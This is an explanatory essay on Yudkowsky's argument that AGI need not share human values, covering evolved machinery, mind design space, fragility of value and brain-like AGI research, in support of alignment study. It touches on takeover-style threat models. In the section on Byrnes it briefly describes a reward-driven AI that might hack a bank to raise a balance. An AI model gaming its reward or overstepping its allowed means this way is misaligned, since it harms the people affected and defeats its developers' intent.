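# Yudkowsky's critique of expecting humanlike values from artificial general intelligence

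## Why people expect humanlike minds: the claim and the psychology behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. People often imagine that such a system would have a human character, and would resent its makers or grow wise and therefore kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the mid-2000s that these expectations are mistaken and come from the way people predict minds of any sort.

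Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He proposed the term "Friendly AI" for the study of how to build an AI with beneficial motives that its makers chose deliberately.

Yudkowsky makes the argument in four texts. The longest is a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2006) circulated as a draft and Oxford University Press published in 2008. It contains the evolutionary explanation of why humans resemble one another and most of the material on bias. The other three are blog posts, now on the forum LessWrong. *Humans in Funny Suits* (30 July 2008) describes the mental procedure behind the bias. *Detached Lever Fallacy* (31 July 2008) argues that a loving upbringing would not make a machine loving, and *Value is Fragile*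 (January 2009) warns that a future that matches human values almost exactly could still be nearly worthless.

Yudkowsky argues that people predict how an AGI will behave by using their own minds as a guide, which is reliable only for minds built like theirs. A system's intelligence alone is therefore no reason to expect it to have human values. Those values depend on specific machinery that evolution built, and an AGI will lack that machinery unless someone deliberately puts it there. Yudkowsky thinks a computer could run humanlike machinery, but he denies that intelligence automatically includes it.

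Yudkowsky also doesn't predict that AI will hate people, since expecting hatred would project a human emotion onto it just as expecting love would. The danger he sees is indifference. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a later post on the same theme, quotes his line "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you." In the chapter, he criticizes optimists and pessimists equally for inferring what a powerful AI would do from what it could do, whether that is curing diseases or wiping out humanity, without asking about its motives.

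### Why human minds are so alike

Yudkowsky's explanation starts with complex adaptations, evolved traits that work only when many interdependent parts are present. Suppose such a trait needs ten genes, and each gene occurs independently in half the population. Only 1 in 1,024 organisms (0.5^10) would have all ten. If each gene occurred in 90% of the population, the share would still be only about 35%.

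By the same calculation, such a trait cannot spread as a package. When each gene is at 50% frequency, an organism that carries one of them has the other nine only once in 512 cases, so the gene almost never helps its carrier. Sexual reproduction also reshuffles genes every generation, which breaks up any full set that arises by chance. Complex machinery therefore has to accumulate piece by piece. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly every organism has A, a gene B that helps only when A is present can spread too, and later changes to A may come to depend on B. By the time ten parts depend on one another, all ten are close to universal.

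Differences of degree survive this process. In Yudkowsky's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He draws on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who call this shared design in humans the psychic unity of humankind. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish which traits are complex adaptations. It is a further claim that kindness is one, rather than something a general-purpose learner picks up from its surroundings.

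As evidence that the unity extends to emotion, Yudkowsky writes that people in every known culture experience joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. This is the view of the psychologist Paul Ekman, whose cross-cultural research led him to call these six the basic emotions. *From seeing to showing* describes how this view dominated the field for decades. The view is now the most disputed factual premise in Yudkowsky's argument.

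The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made the best-known challenge in a 2019 review. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary substantially with culture and situation, and the same face can go with several emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analyses photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately consistent faces.

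Newer and much larger data sets partly support Ekman's side. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, asked 5,833 people in six countries, including Ethiopia and Venezuela, to photograph themselves copying expressions and to rate what each one conveyed. They trained a neural network to predict each country's ratings from the copied faces, without giving it any translation between the languages. It found 28 dimensions of expression, 21 of them with strong evidence of universality. Anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness kept their meanings across the six countries. But the ratings concern what a face conveys, which may differ from what the person feels. A 2026 review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, suggests that both camps are partly right, because spontaneous expressions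 largely support universality while posed ones show the influence of culture.

Yudkowsky's argument depends little on facial expressions. Jealousy and regret seem to have no distinctive expression, and *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion can have evolved without one. If Lisa Feldman Barrett is right, he loses some support for a strong form of psychic unity, but humans would still share a brain architecture that no AI has by default. And if emotions differ between human cultures, expecting them in a machine seems even less reasonable. But the more culture shapes human feeling, the more of human motivation is learned, and the more likely it is that an AI could learn it too, which could weaken his argument.

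### Using one's own brain as the model

*Humans in Funny Suits* argues that people predict one another by using their own brains as models, because the brain is far too complicated to predict by tracking neurons. To predict what an angry man will do, an observer has her own brain imitate what she knows of his situation, beliefs and mood, which produces a faint version of his anger in her. She notices what this inclines her to do and expects him to do the same. She doesn't need to understand how anger works, because their brains are of the same type and produce it by the same mechanism. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference and argues that it evolved because other humans were the only minds that human ancestors had to model in any detail.

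People do allow for differences between minds. A cheerful woman can see that her brother is furious and take that into account when predicting what he will do. But she changes only the input to her prediction, and still relies on her own mind to work out how fury leads to action. If the other mind works differently, no change to the input will correct the prediction. The error is hard to notice because the method still produces an answer. Someone who tries to picture a world with four spatial dimensions notices that she can't, whereas someone who wonders how an AGI would feel about taking orders from slower creatures immediately thinks of an answer that seems sensible.

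Philosophers and psychologists call the general idea simulation theory, and not all of them accept it. The main rival view is that people apply a tacit theory of how minds work. Yudkowsky's conclusion would mostly hold under that view too, since a theory people acquired from dealing with humans would be a theory of human minds, although it might be easier to revise. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares add that an AI can't use its own mind as a shortcut for predicting people and must learn its model of them from scratch.

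His chapter illustrates the error with the covers of old pulp science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect would want her. He saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, so he assumed that any creature that saw her would respond to it. Yudkowsky calls this the "mind projection fallacy", a term he takes from the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes for mistaking a fact about one's own mind for a property of the thing one is looking at.

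Yudkowsky imagines the illustrator responding to an objection. The illustrator concedes that the monster starts out liking hard exoskeletons, but argues that it will realise soft skin is nicer once it meets humans, and that an advanced species could re-engineer its own tastes. Calling skin "nicer" assumes the human preference again. Perhaps the species could change its tastes, but a creature that likes exoskeletons has no motive to make itself like skin, any more than a decent person wants a pill that would make murder enjoyable.

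The same gap exists in the hope that an AGI will become clever enough to see that kindness is better and then rewrite itself. A moral realist can answer that any rational mind has reason to value kindness, unlike soft skin. This is a serious position, but it needs its own argument, and Yudkowsky rejects it. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he allows that values might be universal among humans, but not among all possible minds.

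### Mind design space

Yudkowsky calls the set of all possible minds mind design space, and he draws humanity as a tiny dot inside it. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. So in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (June 2008), he treats "What will AIs be like?" as a trick question, because anyone asking it assumes that AIs are a natural class like humans, with a shared architecture that lets one answer cover them all. He compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. A well-formed question has to specify a design, such as what a system with a particular structure, produced by a particular process, would try to bring about.

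Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds, considering only those that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all of these minds do something has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. This weakens confident predictions of both friendly and hostile AI. It also implies that humanlike minds on silicon are possible.

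We can't infer from how many minds are possible how likely an AI is to be humanlike, because engineers don't draw minds at random. They build what they know how to build from the materials they have, and the result could be close to a human mind or very far from one. Yudkowsky's claim in the chapter that the size of the space of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning" is right only about inferences from intelligence alone. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short later statement of the idea, accepts that one can still reason about properties that most designs might share.

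Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, points out that AI systems have no ancestors that struggled to survive as single bodies, so nobody should assume that a capable one will resemble an animal. He adds that the "rational agent" of AI theory began as an idealised human. On that view, the single-minded AGI that Yudkowsky fears could also be a product of anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in the chapter, where he admits that dividing a mind into capability and motive is useful but anthropomorphic.

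### God and the supercomputer

Yudkowsky cites an experiment on whether people project human traits without noticing. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996) played university students eight short recorded stories in which God acts. In one, a rock traps a boy's leg in a river, and he prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere but before long pushes the rock aside. After each story, the students heard statements and marked whether each had been in the story. Forty-four of the statements concerned plain facts, and 22 ascribed a human limitation to God, such as finishing one prayer before turning to the next. The correct answer for those 22 was always no.

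The students answered 86.2% of the factual items correctly but only 38.8% of the items about God. On most of the God items, they remembered a limitation that nobody had mentioned. Yet 17 of the 18 who also filled in a questionnaire about their beliefs had agreed that God can do several mental tasks at once.

Another 15 students heard the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a supercomputer in the year 4093 whose sensors cover every square centimetre of the Earth and which acts in many places at once. Fourteen made no mistakes in a quiz on this description. The students then got 49.1% of the Uncomp items right, compared with 81.5% of the factual ones, and some recalled Uncomp moving about, which the description rules out. Yudkowsky fairly summarises this as people anthropomorphising the computer, though less than they did God.

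Yudkowsky leaves out a follow-up in which Barrett and Keil gave 81 other students the stories in print, with unlimited time. Students who read about God scored 62% on the critical items, after an adjustment for their accuracy on the facts. Those told to think of God as "radically different from a human" did no better, scoring 56%. But students who read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, invented beings whose powers they could look up on a sheet, scored over 92%. A specific description almost eliminated the error, which fits Yudkowsky's advice to reason from a mind's actual makeup. The result also suggests that people who work slowly from a specification, as engineers sometimes do, are less prone to the bias than he implies.

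Peter Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, doubts that the error came from the students themselves. The river story says that God helped the boy "though" God was busy in another part of the world. That word makes sense only if distance and a prior task would normally delay God, so competent readers infer that they would. Westh's explanation fits the data about as well as the original one, and he proposes testing it by rerunning the experiment without such hints. The difference may not matter much for AI, since many people also encounter AGI in stories.

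A bigger weakness, for Yudkowsky's purposes, is that the experiment measured ideas about location and attention rather than values. Barrett and Keil never tested whether students credited Uncomp with human motives it lacked, and could hardly have done so, because their description gave it programs for ethics and emotions. Later work on religion comes somewhat closer. Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) report in a review that adults separate God's mind from human minds when they answer explicitly, but do so much less in their implicit responses. Participants in *Attributes of God* (2016) ascribed human psychological traits to God more readily than bodily ones, and the psychological traits are the ones that concern Yudkowsky. But God is an awkward stand-in for a machine, because many believers hold as doctrine that God has a mind and cares about people.

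Even if all this psychology is right, it doesn't show that an AGI will lack human values, because a bad method can produce a true belief. Yudkowsky knows this well. Nineteen days before *Humans in Funny Suits*, he published a post called *The Genetic Fallacy*, the standard name for judging a belief by its origin. The psychology shows only that people don't have good reason to expect a kindly AGI just because the idea feels natural. Whether the expectation is false depends on where human values come from and whether the ways people actually build AI could reproduce them.

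## The theoretical argument: upbringing, evolved machinery and fragile value

Some people accept that an AGI wouldn't start out humanlike but hope that upbringing could make it so. They suggest that a young machine with patient, affectionate parents will turn out well, as most children do. Yudkowsky, who had often heard this proposal, answers it in *Detached Lever Fallacy*.

### Levers without machinery

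The title comes from an old science fiction show that Yudkowsky never saw but heard about from a man at a convention. The heroes have to steer through asteroid belts, while their alien enemies can dematerialise their ships and fly straight through. When the heroes capture an alien ship, their captain pries a lever off the bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controls is still on the alien ship.

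Yudkowsky thinks AI programmers made the same mistake when they filled databases with statements such as "apple is a fruit". Someone who reads the word "apple" has a brain that can recognise an apple from an unfamiliar angle, guide a hand to pick it up and remember how it tastes. The word can trigger all this in another person because their brain has the same machinery. A database that holds only the word has the lever but not the machinery it operates. Yudkowsky doesn't rule out a computer having that machinery. The alien ship can dematerialise things, so dematerialising is possible, and a patient engineer could study the ship and build another.

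People credit the lever, he argues, because they notice what changes. The word "apple" comes and goes, while the brain regions that give it meaning are always there, and most people don't know they exist. Upbringing misleads people in the same way. Parents differ in kindness, but every child has a human brain. So a study of a thousand families might find that kind parents tend to raise kind children, but it couldn't measure what having a human brain contributes.

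He explains the hidden contribution with the example of fur. A species that grows thick fur only in the cold needs more genetic machinery than one that grows it in all weathers, because it also needs genes for sensing cold and for linking that sensor to fur growth. This is a conditional response, an evolved rule that produces a trait only when the environment supplies a certain cue. But anyone who moves the animal somewhere cold and watches its fur thicken will be tempted to think that the cold alone caused the change.

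Yudkowsky thinks human kindness is partly a conditional response. People tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, which is a good strategy when the same individuals meet repeatedly. A loving home would then bring out kindness by cueing machinery the child already has. He illustrates how much machinery this takes with the example of a fish, which could not be raised as a Mormon.

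To build an AI that becomes kind only if its parents are kind, programmers would have to supply the kindness, a way of detecting good parenting and a connection between the two. An AI that is kind whatever its childhood needs only the kindness. Yudkowsky concludes that unconditional kindness is easier to program, so anyone who can't build it can't build the conditional version either. An AI that cares only about making paperclips would still care only about paperclips after a happy childhood. By the same reasoning, an AI that its makers treated badly wouldn't grow resentful unless someone had built that response into it.

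The fur coat example favours Yudkowsky because the genes contain everything needed to make the fur. A child in France, by contrast, doesn't need genes for French vocabulary, and a genome that specified the vocabulary would have to be larger than one that builds a brain able to learn it. When the environment supplies the content, the conditional trait can be simpler than the fixed one. Yudkowsky replies that learning the right things from the environment is the difficult part, and that an unprogrammed computer isn't a blank slate that can simply be taught. That is true, but it doesn't settle how specialised the learner has to be.

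He also assumes that programmers write an AI's responses line by line. Developers now train systems on data and get behaviour that none of them would know how to program. People who can't program kindness might therefore still produce it by training, though they may find it hard to tell whether they have succeeded.

### Creoles and chimpanzees raised as children

Yudkowsky's example of inborn machinery is creole languages, which arose where people without a common language were thrown together, often on colonial plantations. On his account, children there took their words from a mixture of "pseudo-languages" without proper syntax, but grew up speaking a true language with a full grammar because their brains supplied the syntax.

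Linguists dispute this account, which owes much to Derek Bickerton. He argued in the 1980s that the children drew on an innate blueprint for grammar. Critics such as Salikoko Mufwene and Michel DeGraff trace much of creole grammar to the European and African languages that adults already spoke, and give those adults a larger part in creating the new language. If the critics are right, creoles still require brains that can learn grammar, but they aren't good evidence that children invent grammar they have never heard.

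Everyone who speaks a creole is human, so creoles can't separate the effects of brain and upbringing. A more direct test, which Yudkowsky doesn't cite, is to give a human upbringing to an animal with a different brain. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. According to Time's *Babe & Ape*, the two lived "precisely similar lives" in a bungalow near Yale's ape research station in Florida. The experiment lasted nine months.

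Kellogg and Kellogg (1933), in *The Ape and the Child*, report that Gua was ahead of Donald at eating with a spoon, drinking from a glass, opening doors and signaling that she needed the toilet. She was more obedient and would kiss people to be forgiven. By the end, she responded to phrases containing 95 different words, compared with his 107, though the Kelloggs treated this count as rough. But she imitated less than Donald, explored and handled objects less, and lost interest sooner. The Kelloggs tried to teach her to say "papa". According to the reference work *How Animals Communicate*, she watched their faces closely and sometimes moved her lips, but never tried to make the sound. Donald didn't learn to say it from these lessons either, although he babbled and she did not.

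The Kelloggs then asked whether Gua could have developed each behaviour without human surroundings. Many of the behaviours in which she equalled or surpassed Donald seemed to depend on her upbringing. They couldn't find any behaviour in which her upbringing had made her fall outside human norms. They stressed how much the environment had achieved, and they listed weaknesses in their design. They thought a repeat should start with an ape no more than a month old and run for longer, since chimpanzees mature faster than children and Gua's early lead might not have lasted.

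Two other psychologists, Keith and Catherine Hayes, came closer to that design. They took in a chimpanzee called Viki a few days after her birth and raised her at home for six years. They taught her to speak by shaping her lips with their hands and rewarding close attempts. She learned four words, "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up", which she said hoarsely and often misused. A colleague recalls in ePsych's *Language and Communication*, part of an online psychology archive, that Keith Hayes said language was the only difference they could find between Viki and normal children. She also made the bark that chimpanzees give when they find food, though she had presumably never heard it from the Hayeses.

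Chimpanzees' failure to speak is weaker evidence about their minds than it looks, because the obstacle may lie partly in the throat. Chimpanzees raised with sign language did better. One, Tatu, had about 135 signs at age five and 215 at 43, according to *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary*. Chimpanzees may also control their voices better than scientists assumed. In *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, Ekström, Gannon and colleagues (2024) analysed old recordings of two other captive chimpanzees and found that both could say something close to "mama". Listeners who believed they were hearing people with speech disorders mostly heard "mama" too. Still, a typical five-year-old child knows thousands of words, and researchers dispute whether any signing ape has used grammar.

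These animals support Yudkowsky's basic point, since much the same upbringing had different results in different brains. Chimpanzees are also close relatives of ours and share much of our emotional makeup. Gua learned from people that a kiss earns forgiveness, but her wish to reconcile with a companion was presumably innate, and an AI wouldn't start with even that wish.

But the chimpanzees fell short mainly in learning human skills, and an AI may be far better than a chimpanzee at learning from people. Neither household tried to test whether an animal could take on human values. The experiments therefore show that upbringing needs suitable machinery to work on, but not how much of that machinery has to be specific to kindness. Keith Hayes later proposed that people inherit mostly a set of drives to seek out certain experiences, and that the rest of intelligence is learned (Bouchard and Johnson,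 2020, *Keith Hayes' Experience-Producing Drives*).

### Almost human values

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that an AGI with most human values, however it acquired them, could still create a nearly worthless future if a single component were missing. He supports this claim, known as the fragility of value, by imagining three minds that each control the future and each lack one component.

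One hypothetical mind has every human value except boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another knows which feelings people enjoy but not that they should be about anything real, so it endlessly feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third places no value on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

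Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one human value whose omission alone would be fatal, though he doesn't think this is true of every value. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he considers this openness a human value too, and expects such a galaxy to exist only if something that wants it is able to create it.

Yudkowsky's example of boredom depends on the difference between terminal values, which are wanted for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are wanted because they help to get something else. Without that distinction, boredom looks like the weakest of his examples, because any intelligent agent has reason to try new things. Exploring helped our ancestors survive, and evolution left their descendants with a desire for novelty that persists when it serves no further purpose. An agent that explores only as a means will stop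 when exploring no longer helps it achieve its goals.

An invented example shows how differently a maximizer and an agent with humanlike boredom can behave. Suppose there are thousands of possible activities, each worth between 1 and 10 points a day, with an average of 5.5, and an agent has 1,000 days to fill. A maximizer with no sense of boredom tries 20 activities, earning 110 points, and finds one worth 10. Since no activity can be worth more, it repeats this one for the remaining 980 days, for a total of 110 + 9,800 = 9,910 points. An agent with a strong version of human boredom does something new every day and earns about 5,500 points, which by the maximizer's standard wastes nearly half of those available.

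If we score both lives by the bored agent's values, counting an activity only the first time, the novelty-seeker still has 5,500 points, but the maximizer has only 110, all from its 20 days of exploring. This is the sort of collapse Yudkowsky has in mind. However, its size depends on how much value an activity loses when repeated. If repeats kept half their value, the maximizer would have 110 + 4,900 = 5,010 points, close to the novelty-seeker's total.

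People also differ in what bores them. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky's fuller treatment of the subject, points out that some people happily play Mario Kart thousands of times. Yudkowsky himself accepts some repetition as harmless, since nobody wants to become bored with breathing. But he thinks a game level played forever would be worthless even if its pixels changed colour slightly each time. So an AI might have a sense of boredom and still get it wrong, by counting as new what a human would consider repetition.

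### Would boredom arise anyway?

Critics reply that an agent stuck in a routine will miss better ways of reaching its goals, so any capable agent would develop something like boredom. Yudkowsky accepts that it would explore. He expects a paperclip maximizer to put a lot of effort into finding efficient methods at first, then less and less as the improvements become smaller, while it uses the best known method "over and over and over again". In a changing world it might never stop searching completely, but it would be looking for better ways to make paperclips and would have no reason to want a new kind of music. The objection is therefore a reason to expect curiosity about useful things to be common among capable agents, but not a reason to expect humanlike boredom.

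A related objection is that if many AIs had to compete in a changing world, those that stopped learning would lose, whereas *Value is Fragile* describes a future in which one set of values wins outright. Some evidence from animals supports this objection. Parrots and dogs, which learn a lot during their lives, suffer when they have nothing to do, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. Yudkowsky concedes that evolved aliens might share our sort of boredom, but he doesn't count on it.

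This is a better objection, because it gives a reason for a trait to last as well as to appear. But competition preserves only traits that help an agent compete. It would favour minds that adapt quickly, and would gradually remove any trait that hindered an agent more than it helped. Friendship and the enjoyment of art might not survive competition among machines, even if they did among our ancestors.

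### Counting minds and aiming at them

Yudkowsky's pessimism also draws on the number of possible minds, although engineers don't pick minds at random. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that a working protein is extremely unlikely to form by chance because so many possible proteins don't work. But evolution can make new proteins through small changes to existing ones. For example, the proteins that let human eyes detect red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges argues that AI developers similarly start from existing systems and human-produced data.

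Yudkowsky also argues that developers could miss the goal they are aiming for even if they don't draw minds at random. A system's false beliefs get corrected when they lead to bad predictions, but a system with a slightly wrong goal can pass every test its makers set, and nothing corrects it until it meets a situation the tests didn't cover. Gyges regards this as another counting argument, though a better one. Whether it succeeds depends on the size and kind of errors that training produces.

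The researcher Katja Grace compares human values to faces, in an analogy that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. If an AI learned human values that well, it probably wouldn't omit boredom altogether. The analogy is less reassuring about a powerful optimizer, which would look for whatever scored highest instead of producing typical examples of what it had learned.

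Carlsmith sets out why that might matter. In ordinary cases, the same things can satisfy two slightly different sets of values. An agent with enormous power can search far beyond those cases, and the overlap may break down there. The outcome that best satisfies the agent's values may then be no better than a random one by the other set. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people push hard to maximize it. Carlsmith doesn't find the argument conclusive, since nobody has shown when the overlap breaks down or how badly.

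### Are humans' values fragile relative to one another?

If the argument holds for any small difference in values, it also applies to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with wonderful experiences that aren't connected to reality. By Yudkowsky's standard, these people would destroy almost everything of value if they controlled the future. Two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure could each fill the universe with something the other found worthless. Carlsmith extends the argument to the absurd conclusion that people can't trust even their own future selves, whose values might have changed slightly after reading a book.

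Carlsmith describes the obvious reply, that humans have similar enough brains and upbringings for most to agree after enough reflection, as a convenient assumption that still lacks a defence. People have far more in common with one another than with an AI, but the argument set no limit on how small a difference could matter, and nobody has shown that people are similar enough that the argument does not apply to them.

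Carlsmith expects that a great many people would do much better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. If so, value can survive at least some differences in values, and an AI with values close to human ones might not be a disaster either. If even small differences were ruinous, putting a human in charge would usually be ruinous too. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against minds that lack something major, such as any concern for conscious beings, and much weaker against minds that differ from us about as much as we differ from one another.

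Carlsmith also suspects that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with unlimited power. People with conflicting values have mostly lived together without having to trust each other with such power, because laws and rival powers kept them in check. These checks would do little to protect humans if competing AIs were all indifferent to them, since people might have nothing to bargain with. Humans would still need at least some of the powerful agents to care what happened to them.

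## Evidence from neuroscience: would a brain-like AGI share human values?

Whether an AGI would care about people may depend on how closely its design resembles a human brain. Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to software that has nothing in common with a brain except the ability to solve problems. It applies least to a neuron-by-neuron computer simulation made from a scan of a particular person's brain. Brain-like AGI falls between the two because it would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's without copying any person's brain.

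Yudkowsky says very little about brain-like AGI in his four texts, and it was mainly other writers who extended his argument to it. He does discuss scanned brains in the 2008 chapter, in a section on whether people should make humans smarter instead of building AI.

### Scanned brains

In that section, Yudkowsky considers a plan to scan people into computers and upgrade them until they are smart enough to deal with AI. He concedes that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity a friendly decision requires. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a faithful scan of a kind person to be indifferent to people.

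Yudkowsky's main objection to simulating a scanned human brain is that it would come too late. The simulation would have to reproduce every biological accident that affects how the brain processes information, which would take far more computing power than the brain itself has. Anyone able to scan a brain in such detail would also have had years to study its circuits, and somebody would probably have built an AI by then. He compares the plan to making a 747 by enlarging a bird, when it would be easier to build the aircraft from scratch.

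Upgrading a scanned brain could also ruin it, because the brain's parts evolved to work within narrow limits. Yudkowsky notes that a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. Engineers could design an AI to improve itself safely, but the human brain did not evolve to do this. Yudkowsky isn't very confident that AI is the better route, and says he might switch jobs if someone found a safer way to enhance humans.

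LessWrong's short wiki entry *Neuromorphic AI* rates AI that copies most of the brain's functions as more dangerous than either whole brain emulation or AI designed from scratch. Such an AI would lack an emulation's faithful copy of human values, and its makers might not understand it well enough to prove it safe. The entry offers no evidence for this claim. To judge it, we need to know which parts of the brain give people their values and whether developers would copy them.

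### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has given the most detailed answer, in a series of posts on brain-like AGI. In the account he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and becomes useful through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome largely specifies. It supplies innate drives, the signals that make some outcomes rewarding or unpleasant before any learning.

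A single learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on what its programmers reward. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a human's differ in much the same way. The squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and the human's might reward social status, though he admits this is a simplification.

He argues that innate drives can't originate in the cortex because genes can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent what. Mice, for example, run from a dark shape that expands overhead, since it is often a bird. The visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on the mouse's experience, so no gene can wire them to an escape circuit before birth. Mice have a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem that can detect the shape and trigger the escape. Humans seem to have a similar detector for faces, which responds to three dark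 blobs in a rough triangle.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, reviews evidence for Byrnes's theory. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, because a general-purpose learner can repeat one design many times, while a large collection of instincts needs many specialised parts. But the same regions also regulate breathing and body temperature, so much of their variety may have nothing to do with motivation.

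Experiments on particular cells provide more direct evidence. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while mothers and experienced fathers care for them. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified cells in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, that become active when mice of either sex look after pups. Destroying these cells severely impaired parental care in both sexes. When the researchers used light to switch the cells on in virgin males, the males attacked pups less and groomed them. Marblestone cites newer work from the same laboratory, which identifies hypothalamic circuits that help make isolated mice seek company.

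The pup experiment shows that a small group of cells can change how an animal treats infants, without the animal being raised differently. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that caring depends on specific machinery. However, grooming a pup is very different from keeping a promise or worrying about strangers, and neuroscientists can't run the same experiment on people.

Human motives also involve concepts that no brainstem circuit could represent. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires feels ashamed, though evolution could not have supplied the concept of a scientific colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem. He thinks laughter, for example, begins as an innate response to slight danger in a safe setting, such as tickling.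 A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of cortical activity come before laughter. As the child's understanding grows, more abstract kinds of harmless danger, such as a joke about an awkward dinner, can set off the same reaction.

If this is right, human values are partly learned but couldn't develop without the innate reactions. Marblestone finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated. Testing them properly would probably require large brain-mapping projects and take years.

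### Why nonhuman motives would be the default

Byrnes sorts possible drives by whether an AGI would need them. It would need curiosity, at least early in training, when it knows too little to see why exploring is useful. It may also need a drive to pay attention to people and language, since a purely curious system could spend forever finding patterns in cloud shapes.

He thinks many other human drives are unnecessary for intelligence, including those behind compassion, guilt and the sense of fairness. His main evidence is that some psychopaths are highly capable. They can explain what is honourable and carry out elaborate plans, but honour doesn't motivate them. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require typical social drives, but weaker evidence that a mind could develop with none, because psychopaths still have some social drives and grew up among other people.

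Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has ever had. Byrnes imagines a developer who wants an AI to make money, so rewards it whenever a bank balance rises. This would work for a while, because a weak system could raise the balance only in ways the developer expected. A more capable one might borrow money or hack the bank.

This is why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have nonhuman motives by default. Developers have to include whatever intelligence requires, or their system won't work. They will probably add rewards for the tasks they want done, because such rewards are easy to write and get quick results. But they will include compassion only if somebody discovers how it works and persuades them it is worth the effort. Copying the cortex would therefore be like taking the lever without the machinery, even though the cortex is most of the brain.

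Jeff Hawkins, a brain researcher who divides the brain in a similar way, doesn't think AGI poses this danger. As Byrnes reads him, Hawkins argues that a cortex has no goals of its own and so is safe by itself. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. A working AGI would need something to steer it, and its safety would depend on what did the steering.

Byrnes accepts part of the case against Yudkowsky's mind design space. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), he writes that there may be only one practical kind of learning algorithm that leads to AGI, and that it may resemble the brain's. But if developers trained a thousand copies of that algorithm with a thousand different reward functions, they could get a thousand very different sets of desires, so we couldn't infer what AGIs would want from how they learn.

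His argument assumes that developers will build AGI this way. Byrnes doesn't expect today's language models to become AGI, and Marblestone acknowledges that if they do, we may learn little about AI safety from this model of the brain.

### The case that brain-like AGI would be humanlike

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and startup founder, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar neuroscience. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell (2022) argues that AGI will be "familiar and anthropomorphic". He says that what a learning system becomes depends on its objective, architecture and training data. He expects all highly intelligent systems to have similar objectives, and AI architectures to converge on the brain's because the brain is already close to the limits of efficiency. The remaining factor is the training data, which he expects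 to come from human culture.

In support of this view, Cannell cites an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex and let the animals see, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by echoes also use "visual" parts of their brains to process the sound. These cases suggest that much of what a region of cortex does depends on its input. But they concern perception, and a brain region can learn to process visual signals without giving the animal or person new motivations.

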